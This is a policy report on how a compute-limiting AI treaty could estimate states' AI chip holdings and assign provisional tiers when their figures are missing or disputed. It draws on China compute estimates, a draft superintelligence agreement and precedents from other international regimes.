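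Under these routes, a country or company that wanted more chips had to prove that it would keep them secure. The rule set no compute threshold for moving a country into the first group, so the classification was simple to administer and difficult to challenge with evidence.

Governments in the middle group objected to their placement. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first group, so the rule split the single market. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy chips without limits. Poland's government also protested. Poland is a close US military ally, and it probably objected to being grouped with countries that had much weaker ties to Washington as much as to the cap itself.

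In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. One reason it gave was that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The caps were therefore never tested, and nobody knows how many countries would have negotiated better terms. BIS returned to restrictions based on country and corporate nationality in its remote-access rule of November 2026.

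A middle default tier might still suit a compute treaty because it limits the harm from an error in either direction. A small state that cannot count its chips would avoid the heaviest duties, and a large state that hides its total would still face some duties. The large state would nevertheless gain from hiding its total, so the technical body would need the power to move it to a higher tier on other evidence. The treaty also could not rely on one exporter's licences, since they would miss smuggled chips and chips from other countries.

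### What the draft superintelligence agreement requires

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States goes much further than either of these. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until that is safe. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and describe their thresholds as best guesses.

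The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a state must report the plans in advance, and inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve them in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

Article V requires each state to find, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every group of linked or co-located AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The state must move any of these chips outside a declared facility into one, and send the Coalition Technical Body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

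Even figures updated every 90 days would become outdated at recent growth rates. If a state's compute grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, a figure that was accurate when submitted would be about 21% too low by the next update. The draft would probably slow this growth, because it lets the coalition limit chip production.

The draft also gives a formula for converting other chips into H100-equivalents, based on their processing performance. This would prevent some disputes over new chips. The formula ignores differences in memory, which the draft says can matter in training but are less important than speed.

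### Undeclared and unverified chips

Several provisions resolve doubt against the state or the owner of the equipment:

- Broken chips count as working until the technical body has certified their destruction.
- A factory must stop making AI chips if the coalition cannot track them or has not yet begun to.
- Owners must switch off AI hardware if the technical body decides that its methods cannot show with enough confidence that nobody is using it for banned activities.
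- If a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the agreement assumes that it is trying to build superintelligence.

The rule on switching off hardware, like ICCAT's ban on unreported catches, can be applied without estimating the missing figure. But an ICCAT member can end its ban by sending its data, whereas under the draft a state could cooperate fully and still have to shut down a data centre because the inspectors' technology was inadequate. Scher and colleagues would accept that outcome because they think a single failure could lead to human extinction. Negotiators of a treaty with more modest aims would find such a rule much harder to justify.

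The fourth provision is a presumption, like the EU's, but it concerns the developer's purpose. The draft does not specify how to rebut it. The technical body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as training for medical technology, so a developer with a harmless purpose would need permission first.

These rules apply to chips and training runs. The draft does not sort states into tiers by compute or define a provisional status for a state whose figures are missing. This gap could matter because Article V gives states 120 days to register all their covered chips, while an appendix allows two years for the smallest groups. If a state registers its large data centres on time but is still finding university clusters of 30 chips ten months later, it is unclear from the draft whether the state is in breach or still has time to finish.

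### Who would decide, and how quickly

The technical body would run the system day to day under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training thresholds or the size at which chip clusters fall under the rules. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

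This time limit is a useful model for provisional tiers because the draft's temporary measure would lapse unless members voted to keep it. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries kept their temporary status for years because ending it took a political decision. However, a state that objected to an urgent reclassification under the draft could make it lapse by delaying a vote for a month.

If one state doubts another's figures, it can ask for an explanation. The other must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If that fails, the Council can help settle the dispute or order a short-notice inspection, and the inspected state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. A state can face at most 20 such inspections a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort,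 members may use force against facilities involved in building superintelligence.

These deadlines are far shorter than the months that Kyoto's procedure allowed. But the draft provides no appeal to an independent body and no rule on which figure counts during the dispute. An inspection also needs the agreement of both Council members, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country's intelligence services monitor the other country and giving both countries everything the technical body collects. Other members would have fewer ways to check on either country.

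Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spreads power more widely. Its council has 15 members, ten of them elected, and a majority can order an inspection. A proposed training run is approved if the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it needs to. In the version by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, a run cannot start until both inspectors have approved it.

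Whether silence counts as approval matters most when the agency is short of staff or its members disagree. If it does, an overworked agency could let a dangerous run go ahead by missing a deadline, but if a run needs explicit approval, either inspector could stop it by doing nothing. Drafters of a compute treaty would face the same choice when a state submits figures that would move it to a lower tier. Keeping the state in its current tier until the technical body replies would be safer for the other members, but it would be fair to the state only if the body had a firm deadline to reply.

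## Estimating a state's AI compute and choosing a tier from the estimate

If a state sent no figures, or figures that the technical body doubted, the body would have to estimate the state's AI compute from outside. China is the best-studied real case. In 2026, researchers published several estimates of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, with central figures ranging from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers chose to count different things.

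### One country, three totals

The most complete count is in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter, added up the chips from every source he could identify:

| Source of compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
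| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips abroad, rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much lower estimate. It puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5%, or slightly more than 1 million H100-equivalents. This covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and excludes smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's total for the same three suppliers is about 1.16 million, so the two estimates are close for the chips they both count.

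Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) later estimated the smuggled chips separately, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents inside the country, close to the 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's first three rows.

The estimates share evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk took its import and Huawei figures from Epoch AI, and both based their smuggling estimates partly on the same 2024 study. A technical body that treated the estimates as independent would be too confident in the result.

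China's tier could easily depend on how the treaty counts chips. With a threshold of 2.5 million, the median estimate would put China below the threshold if the treaty counted chips by location and above it if it counted them by user.

Smuggled and rented chips are also the hardest to see. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that they probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's fleet, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is twice Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling but within its range. Nanos, Patel and Sherman's firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the 1.5-gigawatt figure, which runs to a later date than Epoch's.

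### A cross-check from demand and an official figure

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated China's compute from demand. He estimated that its chatbots, business software, surveillance and other AI services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. If the chips that serve users are busy 55% of the time, China needs about 431,000 H100-equivalents for these services, plus 128,000 for training. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which brought his estimate of the total to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

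Corvino and Zakaria did not compare results until they had finished, but the match is weak confirmation because Corvino's total depends heavily on the share of chips working. The total would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%. The method also seems to count idle time twice, since the 55% adjustment already covers chips waiting for requests. Applying the 20% directly to the chips at work would give only about 1.4 million.

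A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. (One petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second.) That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the speech meant 16-bit operations, but about 800,000 if it meant 8-bit operations, because an H100 performs those twice as fast. A treaty questionnaire would have to specify the bit length, or an honest declaration could be wrong by a factor of two.

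### Sales, production and trade records

Estimates based on company accounts have the smallest errors. ChinaTalk's range for legal imports runs from only 14% below the median to 24% above it, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The range for Chinese-made chips is wider, from 38% below to 22% above, partly because researchers are unsure how Huawei's chips compare with an H100.

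When a manufacturer reveals little, analysts can estimate its output from its supplies. In September 2026, Epoch AI used the memory available to Huawei to estimate the company's 2026 production at 1.5 million chips: 750,000 with ordinary memory, 430,000 with stockpiled and previously smuggled high-speed memory, and 320,000 with newer supplies. A Wall Street Journal report gave the same total. These chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's figure for all the Chinese-made chips sold by the end of 2025, so any estimate for that date is already well out of date.

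The figures behind a compute estimate can change a great deal. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a reported Huawei target of 400,000 chips for 2025, but Epoch AI now estimates that the company made 800,000 that year. Outdated data on the cloud company Oracle also inflated Epoch AI's world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents until Epoch AI corrected it in April 2026, according to its *Changelog*. The error was only 5% of the world total, but it was about as large as Epoch AI's figure for all Chinese owners.

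Customs records can reveal chips missing from company accounts. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases implies prices of roughly $15,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent. If the $3.2 billion difference was all spent on AI servers, it would have bought between 130,000 and 210,000 H100-equivalents.

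But mismatched trade figures often have innocent causes. Nanos and colleagues report that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records in exports to China. China lists the country that made the goods, whereas Taiwan lists the country it ships them to, so a server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's records. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the machines contain AI chips because the average price on some routes is $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs.

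### Estimating what smugglers hide

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. The first method started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted that total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sold, which gave 700,000. Combining the two produced the median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

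Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI thinks investigators have found between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, and the same list of cases implies eight times as many diverted chips at a 10% detection rate as at 80%. At the top of the final range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

One news story can also change these estimates. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after US prosecutors accused people linked to the server maker Supermicro of a large diversion scheme. If a state's tier depended on such an estimate, it could change because of a court case in another country.

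Counting chips in person does not always establish how many a company has. Grunewald describes an audit of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. In late 2025 Nvidia found about 86,000 of them. After visiting more warehouses, it said it had identified substantially all the chips, but it did not publish the number it found there. Two data-centre operators on Nvidia's list of visits said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Treaty inspectors would probably need the serial number of every chip, because a count alone cannot show whether the same chips were already counted at another site.

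### Power and satellite images

An outside body could also add up the data centres it can identify in images. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI judged from an August 2026 image that one building was operating, because it was structurally complete and some of its cooling-tower fans had left coloured traces of movement. Analysts can estimate how much power the computers can use from the cooling equipment, then convert that power to compute using what they know about Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives estimates of 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

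The estimate depends on which buildings are counted and which chips they contain. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the campus's AI capacity at up to 286 megawatts. If all of that powered the same chips, the campus would have about 136,000 H100-equivalents. If the 170 megawatts powered chips as efficient as OpenAI's, it would have about 150,000. Either change would raise this one campus above a threshold of 100,000.

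Power is even less informative about a whole country's AI compute, because many data centres do little AI work. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and reports that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. If all 24 gigawatts powered AI chips like those at Horinger, China would have over 11 million H100-equivalents, about four times ChinaTalk's estimate.

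Power figures are better for testing whether a claim is possible. Grunewald cites a Bangkok company that reportedly received $2.5 billion of servers. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity in total. A technical body could reasonably ask where they were.

Lists of known sites tend to undercount compute. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. According to *US vs China*, a website that compiles data on the two countries, Epoch AI's cluster list for March 2025 included 110,000 H100-equivalents in China and covered 10–20% of world cluster performance.

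Rented compute leaves almost no physical trace in the country that uses it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is based on the compute that cloud providers own and American laboratories do not use. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would disclose it. If a treaty counted chips by user, requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers would probably reduce the error in the estimate more than better satellite images would.

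### What outsiders can and cannot verify

Two studies from 2025 suggest that a state's total compute is easier to check than how the state uses it. According to Harack and colleagues, other states can learn roughly what a country has invested in chips and power without its cooperation, through methods such as satellite images and intelligence, but they cannot reliably learn what the chips are computing. They conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

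The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more optimistic about some of these checks. It says inspectors could verify, now or soon, how much compute there is, where it is, and how it is divided between training and running models. It also describes power meters that detect tampering and could be added to existing data centres. These would record how much energy the chips used but not what they were calculating. The board does not think self-reporting can replace outside checks.

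However, the board's list concerns compute that inspectors can reach. It does not give an error margin for a national total that includes hidden chips, and the Chinese estimates suggest that this margin could be large.

### From a range to a tier

The technical body must choose one tier even when its range crosses a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the state's true compute is above the threshold, *H* the harm of placing the state too high, and *L* the harm of placing it too low. If the body chooses the upper tier, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. If it chooses the lower tier, the expected harm is *p* × *L*. The upper tier has the lower expected harm when

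*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *L*)

Suppose the threshold is 100,000 reference chips. The body's median estimate for a state is 80,000, with a 90% range from 40,000 to 160,000. This range is symmetrical in ratios, half the median to twice the median, which suits a log-normal distribution. The calculation has three steps:

1. The spread of the distribution is ln 2 ÷ 1.645, or 0.421, because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle.
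2. The threshold is 1.25 times the median, so it lies ln 1.25 ÷ 0.421, or 0.53, standard deviations above it.
3. The probability of a value higher than that is about 30%.

If the state has a 30% chance of belonging in the upper tier and the two errors are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50% and the state stays in the lower tier. If placing it too low is three times as harmful as placing it too high, the cut-off is 25% and the state moves to the upper tier. With *H* as the harm of placing it too high, the expected harm is then 0.30 × 3*H*, or 0.9*H*, for the lower tier and 0.7*H* for the upper tier.

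Officials can get the same answer without calculating a probability. With a cut-off of 25%, a state goes up whenever the 75th percentile of its estimate is above the threshold. Here the 75th percentile is about 106,000, so the state moves up. Each ratio of harms corresponds to a percentile in this way:

| *L* compared with *H* | Cut-off | Percentile to use | Value in the example | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
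| Equal | 50% | 50th | 80,000 | lower |
| Twice as large | 33% | 67th | 96,000 | lower |
| Three times as large | 25% | 75th | 106,000 | upper |
| Nine times as large | 10% | 90th | 137,000 | upper |

Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol also used the 75th percentile. If the AI treaty used it to choose tiers, that would mean its members considered placing a state too low three times as harmful as placing it too high.

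The formula assigns the same harm to every error in the same direction, although missing 1,000 chips above the threshold surely matters less than missing 100,000. The simplification makes little difference in this example. The state moves up once *L* is more than 2.35 times *H*, compared with 2.24 times if harm rose in proportion to the distance from the threshold.

### Who decides how harmful each error is

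The state in the example changes tier somewhere between a ratio of two and a ratio of three. No measurement can show which ratio is right, because harms such as one state's lost secrets and other members' lost confidence in the treaty have no common unit.

Members could fix one ratio in the treaty before anyone makes an estimate. The technical body should not set the ratio, because it could reach any result it wanted by choosing the ratio case by case. Agreeing on a ratio would be easiest for states that do not know which side of a threshold they will be on, but the largest states know roughly where they stand and would bargain for a ratio that suits them. Negotiators might find it easier to agree on a percentile, as Kyoto's did, than on how much harm an inspection causes.

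A single ratio would also ignore differences between duties. An unnecessary annual report is a small burden on a state, so a low cut-off seems fair for reporting, but intrusive inspections could justify a higher one.

### Estimates from a rival's intelligence

A state could object that its rivals supplied the evidence against it. This objection is partly fair in China's case, because much of the public evidence comes from American prosecutors, journalists and analysts. ChinaTalk calls on the US government to monitor China's compute more closely. Corvino added 50% to a Chinese laboratory's published figure for training compute because he suspected under-reporting. That adjustment adds at most about 8% to his total, but China could fairly ask for the evidence behind it.

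Secret intelligence would be harder to assess. Suppose a rival tells the technical body that the state in the example has another 30,000 chips at a hidden site. If the claim is true, the probability that the state is above the threshold rises from 30% to 62%. If the body gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, the overall probability is 36%. That exceeds a cut-off of one-third, so a report the body considers probably false would be enough to move the state to a higher tier.

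A rival state could mislead the body even with accurate reports, by sharing evidence of hidden chips and withholding evidence that chips had been broken or sold. But intelligence may be the only sign of a concealed data centre, so excluding it altogether would go too far. A safer rule would let the body use intelligence reports to request an explanation or an inspection, but count the extra chips only once it has evidence that the accused state can see and answer.

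### Whether publishing the method invites gaming

Nvidia's sales to China show how companies respond to a published measure. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its limits on arithmetic performance in 2023. The H20 performs about 15% as many operations per second as Nvidia's H200, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. China bought almost 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. A state near a treaty threshold could likewise buy chips whose official score understates their usefulness.

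In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares chips for running models by their memory and communication speed as well as their arithmetic performance. A treaty could adopt a broader measure like this, but governments would then have more conversion factors to dispute.

A state could also try to make the estimate of its compute less certain. Suppose the median estimate is 125,000 chips, with a 90% range from half to twice that figure. The state then has a 70% probability of being above the threshold of 100,000. If it hides enough evidence to widen the range to between a quarter and four times the median, the probability falls to 60%. With a cut-off of two-thirds, the state would drop to the lower tier. With a cut-off of 50% or less, it would stay in the higher tier however wide the range became, as long as the median stayed above the threshold. This is a good reason not to treat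 placing a state too high as a worse error than placing it too low.

A state below the threshold benefits from openness. If the state with a median of 80,000 supplied records that narrowed its range to 60,000–107,000, the probability that it exceeds the threshold would fall from 30% to 10%. It would then stay in the lower tier even with a cut-off of 25%. A state that successfully concealed its chips would still gain, because concealment would lower the median itself.

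Keeping the whole method secret would prevent some of this gaming, but a state could not challenge an estimate it did not understand. The technical body could publish its formula, conversion factors and cut-off but keep the timing of satellite images and the choice of sites to check confidential. It should also publish its past ranges once inspections have established the true figures. About nine in ten of those figures should fall within the body's 90% ranges. If only six in ten did, the body would have to widen its ranges and recalculate the probabilities behind its current classifications.

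## A provisional tier rule for an AI treaty, applied to three states

Eight existing regimes deal with missing or disputed figures as follows:

| Regime | Status in the meantime | Who must prove what | Who makes the estimate | What changes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Temporary place in the lighter or heavier class | The country must report in time to keep the lighter class | Ozone Secretariat | Future class and some unpaid debts |
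| UN scale | Rate based on an estimated income | A member must supply some debt figures to get debt relief | UN Statistics Division | The next scale, without refunds |
| IMF quotas | Existing quota | No formal rule | IMF staff | The next calculated share, and the quota only if members agree |
| Kyoto Protocol | Emissions estimate biased against the state | The state must show that it used the agreed methods | Expert review team | Commitment years until a deadline, but not the base year |
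| WTO trade remedies | Duty based on the facts available | The authority needs evidence, but weaker evidence will do if the exporter withholds its own | National investigating authority | The duty, after a review or a lost dispute |
| Atlantic tuna (ICCAT) | Ban on keeping the unreported species | The member must report, even if its catch is zero | Nobody, as the ban needs no estimate | The ban ends once the data arrive |
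| EU budget | Contribution based on forecast income | The member reports and Eurostat checks | The Commission and the members | Contributions for past years that are still open |
| EU AI Act | Stricter class | The developer must show that its model is an exception | The developer | The duties end when the developer hears that it has won |

Only the EU budget routinely recalculates what a member owed for past years, and these corrections involve only money. When an interim status governs conduct, as with tuna bans and the AI Act, correcting it mostly changes what is allowed or required from then on.

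A state near a threshold could avoid duties by leaving chips out of its report. A compute treaty would therefore need estimates closer to the Kyoto Protocol's, which are deliberately cautious, than to the neutral ones of the UN and the IMF.

### Five possible defaults

Keeping a state's last verified tier is the easiest default to defend, because it rests on a figure that the treaty's own procedure has accepted. A rival could not raise the state's duties just by making an allegation. However, the figure ages quickly. If a state's compute grows 2.6 times a year, like the world's, a total of *C* stays below a threshold of *T* for

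ln(*T* ÷ *C*) ÷ ln 2.6 years

The treaty could use this formula to give each verified figure an expiry date, although one large shipment could still take a state over the threshold before that date. This default also does not work for states that inspectors have never checked, which at first would be nearly all of them.

The technical body's estimate would draw on the most evidence and often be closest to the truth. But a state that knows it has more chips than the body thinks would gain by staying silent. Careful estimates also take time, and a small staff could hardly produce one for every member every year.

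A presumption of the higher tier puts pressure on the party that usually has the evidence, but it penalizes a government that has no figure to give. In a treaty with several tiers, it could also give a country with a few university clusters the same duties as the United States. Limiting the presumption to one tier above the state's last verified tier would avoid the worst cases.

Placing states in the lower tier by default would classify most of them correctly, because so much of the world's compute is in the United States and China. It would also spare small states pointless inspections. But the treaty's main task would be to find the few states that belong in a higher tier, and this default would give those states a reason not to report.

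The last option is to leave the state unclassified, which avoids pretending to know the answer. The World Bank does this with national income.

### The World Bank's unclassified countries

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by income per person every 1 July. According to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), a country's group stays the same until the following June even if its figures change, and the Bank can leave a country out if recent data are unavailable.

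Venezuela lost its place in the upper-middle-income group in 2021 for this reason. Ethiopia became unclassified in July 2025 because the World Bank could not determine its average exchange rate, as Getachew (2025) reported. Both countries were classified again in July 2026. El Carabobeño's *Venezuela reaparece en el Banco Mundial como país de ingreso medio bajo* (2026) reports that Venezuela is now lower-middle-income, and a copy of the new list, *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026), lists Ethiopia as low-income. The new edition covers 218 economies, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), and appears to leave none unclassified.

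The World Bank could leave Ethiopia and Venezuela without an income group because it uses the groups partly for analysis and keeps a separate list for lending. It still listed Ethiopia as eligible for its concessional loans and Venezuela for its ordinary ones.

An unclassified state in a compute treaty would still need to know whether inspectors could enter its data centres. If all duties depended on the tier, an unclassified state would have no duties and would be better off than a state in the lowest tier. The "unclassified" label could work only if the treaty also listed minimum duties for states given that label.

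The Bank's 2026 update also shows how corrected data can move a country across a threshold. Jordan moved up a group after new accounts showed that its economy was nearly 10% larger than statisticians had thought, although growth also helped. Togo moved up mainly because a census reduced its estimated population by 11.7%, which by itself raises income per person by about 13%.

### When an unwelcome default draws out information

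The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term "penalty default" in a 1989 article on contracts. A default rule fills a gap the parties left in a contract. A penalty default fills the gap with terms that at least one party would dislike, which gives that party a reason to reveal what it knows and negotiate something better.

Their main example is the 1854 English case Hadley v Baxendale, which Karkkainen (2006) summarises in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*. A miller sued a shipper for the profits he lost when a replacement crankshaft for his mill arrived late. The court held that the shipper did not owe lost profits unless he had known of the special circumstances. A customer with an unusual amount at stake therefore has to tell the shipper about it in advance.

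Karkkainen finds similar rules in American environmental law. Under California's Proposition 65, a business must warn people whom it exposes to listed chemicals unless it can show that the risk is insignificant. For carcinogens, that usually means at most one extra cancer per 100,000 people exposed for life. The rule makes businesses produce evidence that regulators would otherwise have to collect. Businesses with fewer than ten employees are exempt, perhaps because they could least afford the tests. Under the Clean Air Act, if a state does not write an adequate plan for meeting air-quality standards, the federal government can write one for it. Under an AI treaty, a technical body that estimates a non-reporting state's compute would have a similar role.

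A penalty default works only if reporting leaves the state better off. Let *r* be the cost of producing the figure, *s* the cost of letting others know it, *T* the burden of the tier that the figure leads to, and *D* the burden of the default. The state gains by reporting when

*r* + *s* + *T* < *D*

Suppose the default is the upper tier, with a burden of 10, and the lower tier has a burden of 1. With invented costs, five kinds of state would respond like this:

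| State | *r* | *s* | *T* | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little compute, figure ready | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Reports |
| Little compute, could count it with some effort | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Counts and reports |
| Little compute, important secrets | 0 | 12 | 1 | 13 | Stays silent |
| Little compute, no means of counting it this year | – | 1 | 1 | – | Has nothing to report |
| A lot of compute, figure ready | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | Stays silent |

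The default gets information from the states that have a figure or can obtain one at a reasonable cost. It punishes the state that cannot count its chips but gets no information from it, since that state has no figure to reveal. Technical help would reduce *r* and could lead that state to report. Confidential handling would reduce *s* for the state with secrets.

The state with a lot of compute ends up in the correct tier even if it reports nothing, but the other members do not learn how much compute it has. The default would have to be worse than the upper tier to make that state report.

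A treaty also cannot raise *D* without limit, because a state can leave or never join. De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, argue that penalty defaults, including threats of trade sanctions, were indispensable in the Montreal Protocol's early years. The Protocol also restricted trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals, which made staying outside costly. A compute treaty might need a similar restriction on chip sales.

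### Why a wrong tier is harder to correct than a wrong bill

The other members can refund a state that has overpaid, with interest, but they cannot undo a training run. At half their peak speed, 130,000 H100s could train a model at the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in about two days. If a state with that many chips spent eighteen months in too low a tier, its developers could train many such models without the scrutiny the upper tier requires. Moving the state up afterwards would not remove those models or any copies the developers had released.

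Placing a state in too high a tier can also do permanent harm. Inspectors who visit a data centre may learn how its operator protects it, who supplies it and which projects use it. They would remember what they had seen even if the treaty required them to destroy their notes.

The choice of tier therefore matters less if members separate the upper tier's duties into those they can largely undo and those they cannot:

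| Upper-tier duty | Apply provisionally? | What members can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Higher contribution to the treaty's budget | Yes | All of it, with interest |
| Preserving purchase and training records | Yes, in both tiers | Nearly all, since operators can delete the records |
| Confidential quarterly totals | Yes | Future reports, but not what officials have already read |
| Notice, and a wait of up to 60 days, before the largest training runs | Yes | Future delays, but not lost time |
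| Counting chips at a disputed site | Only if needed to settle the tier | Very little |
| Full inspections of data centres | Wait | Nothing that inspectors have learned |
| Removing or destroying chips | Wait | Little, and at great expense |

Preserving records is probably the most useful provisional duty. Operators could keep their invoices, power readings and training logs in sealed storage on their own premises. The technical body would hold only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the file. Inspectors would open the records only if the state turned out to belong in the upper tier, and they could then at least find out what its developers had trained. The fingerprints would not show whether the records were accurate in the first place, so inspectors would still have to compare the records with suppliers' accounts.

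The waiting period is harder to justify, because a delay sets developers back in a fast-moving industry. But it only postpones a run, which nobody can reverse once it is complete. A 60-day limit would give the technical body time to ask questions without letting it block a project indefinitely.

Under this division of duties, a state with a lot of compute would rather keep its provisional tier forever, because full inspections would not begin until inspectors had verified its total. The postponement of full inspections therefore has to end for a state that refuses to cooperate.

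### An illustrative rule

The following rule is original to this report, and no government or treaty body has proposed it. It assumes a treaty with two tiers, divided at 100,000 H100-equivalents. The treaty counts chips by location, regardless of who owns or uses them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2030 | Deadline for states to report their compute at the end of 2029 |
| 14 April 2030 | The technical body notifies any state whose figures are missing or doubtful, specifies what it needs, and offers help and confidential handling |
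| 30 June 2030 | The body sends the state its estimate, with the range, method and evidence |
| 15 August 2030 | Deadline for the state's reply |
| 15 September 2030 | The body assigns a provisional tier and gives its reasons |
| 15 March 2031 | The body reviews the tier |
| 15 September 2031 | The provisional tier expires unless the body renews it with a fresh estimate |

Until 15 September 2030, the state stays in its last verified tier, or in the lower tier if it has never had a verified one. If a provisional tier expires without renewal, the state returns to that same default tier. The state can send new figures at any time, and the body must respond within 30 days.

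Independent experts decide whether a state has refused to cooperate, using a test of conduct like the one in WTO law. For a state that has cooperated, the body uses the median of its own estimate. For a state that has refused, it uses the 75th percentile, as reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol did. Members fix both percentiles in the treaty.

If the state is still refusing at the review, members that export chips also suspend large deliveries to it. If it is still refusing when the body renews an upper-tier classification, full inspections become compulsory. These steps make the default worse than the upper tier, which gives even a state with a lot of compute a reason to report.

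The expiry date makes the body look at new evidence at least once a year. It does not require a vote, which avoids the delays seen under the Montreal Protocol.

Suppose that upper-tier members pay $4 million a year towards the treaty's budget and lower-tier members pay $1 million. Three invented states receive provisional tiers on 15 September 2030. On 15 March 2032, eighteen months later, inspectors verify their totals, and each result contradicts the provisional tier:

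| State | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Provisional tier | Verified total | Correct tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cannot count its chips | 80,000 | 40,000–160,000 | lower | 130,000 | upper |
| B: refuses to report | 80,000 | 40,000–160,000 | upper | 70,000 | lower |
| C: disputes foreign-owned data centres | 120,000 | 90,000–180,000 | upper | 95,000 | lower |

A and B have the same estimate, but the median of 80,000 keeps A in the lower tier and the 75th percentile of about 106,000 puts B in the upper one. The example assumes at first that each state's compute stayed constant for the eighteen months.

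### State A cannot count its chips

Private companies own all of State A's data centres, and no law requires them to disclose what they contain. The government explains this before the August deadline and sends the customs and electricity records it has. It also accepts the offer of help, and visiting statisticians show officials how to run a survey. Parliament passes a disclosure law.

The technical body had estimated a 30% chance that A was above the threshold, so errors like this would be fairly common. Once inspectors verify 130,000 H100-equivalents, A gets 90 days to prepare for its new duties and then moves to the upper tier. The treaty does not record a breach for the earlier period.

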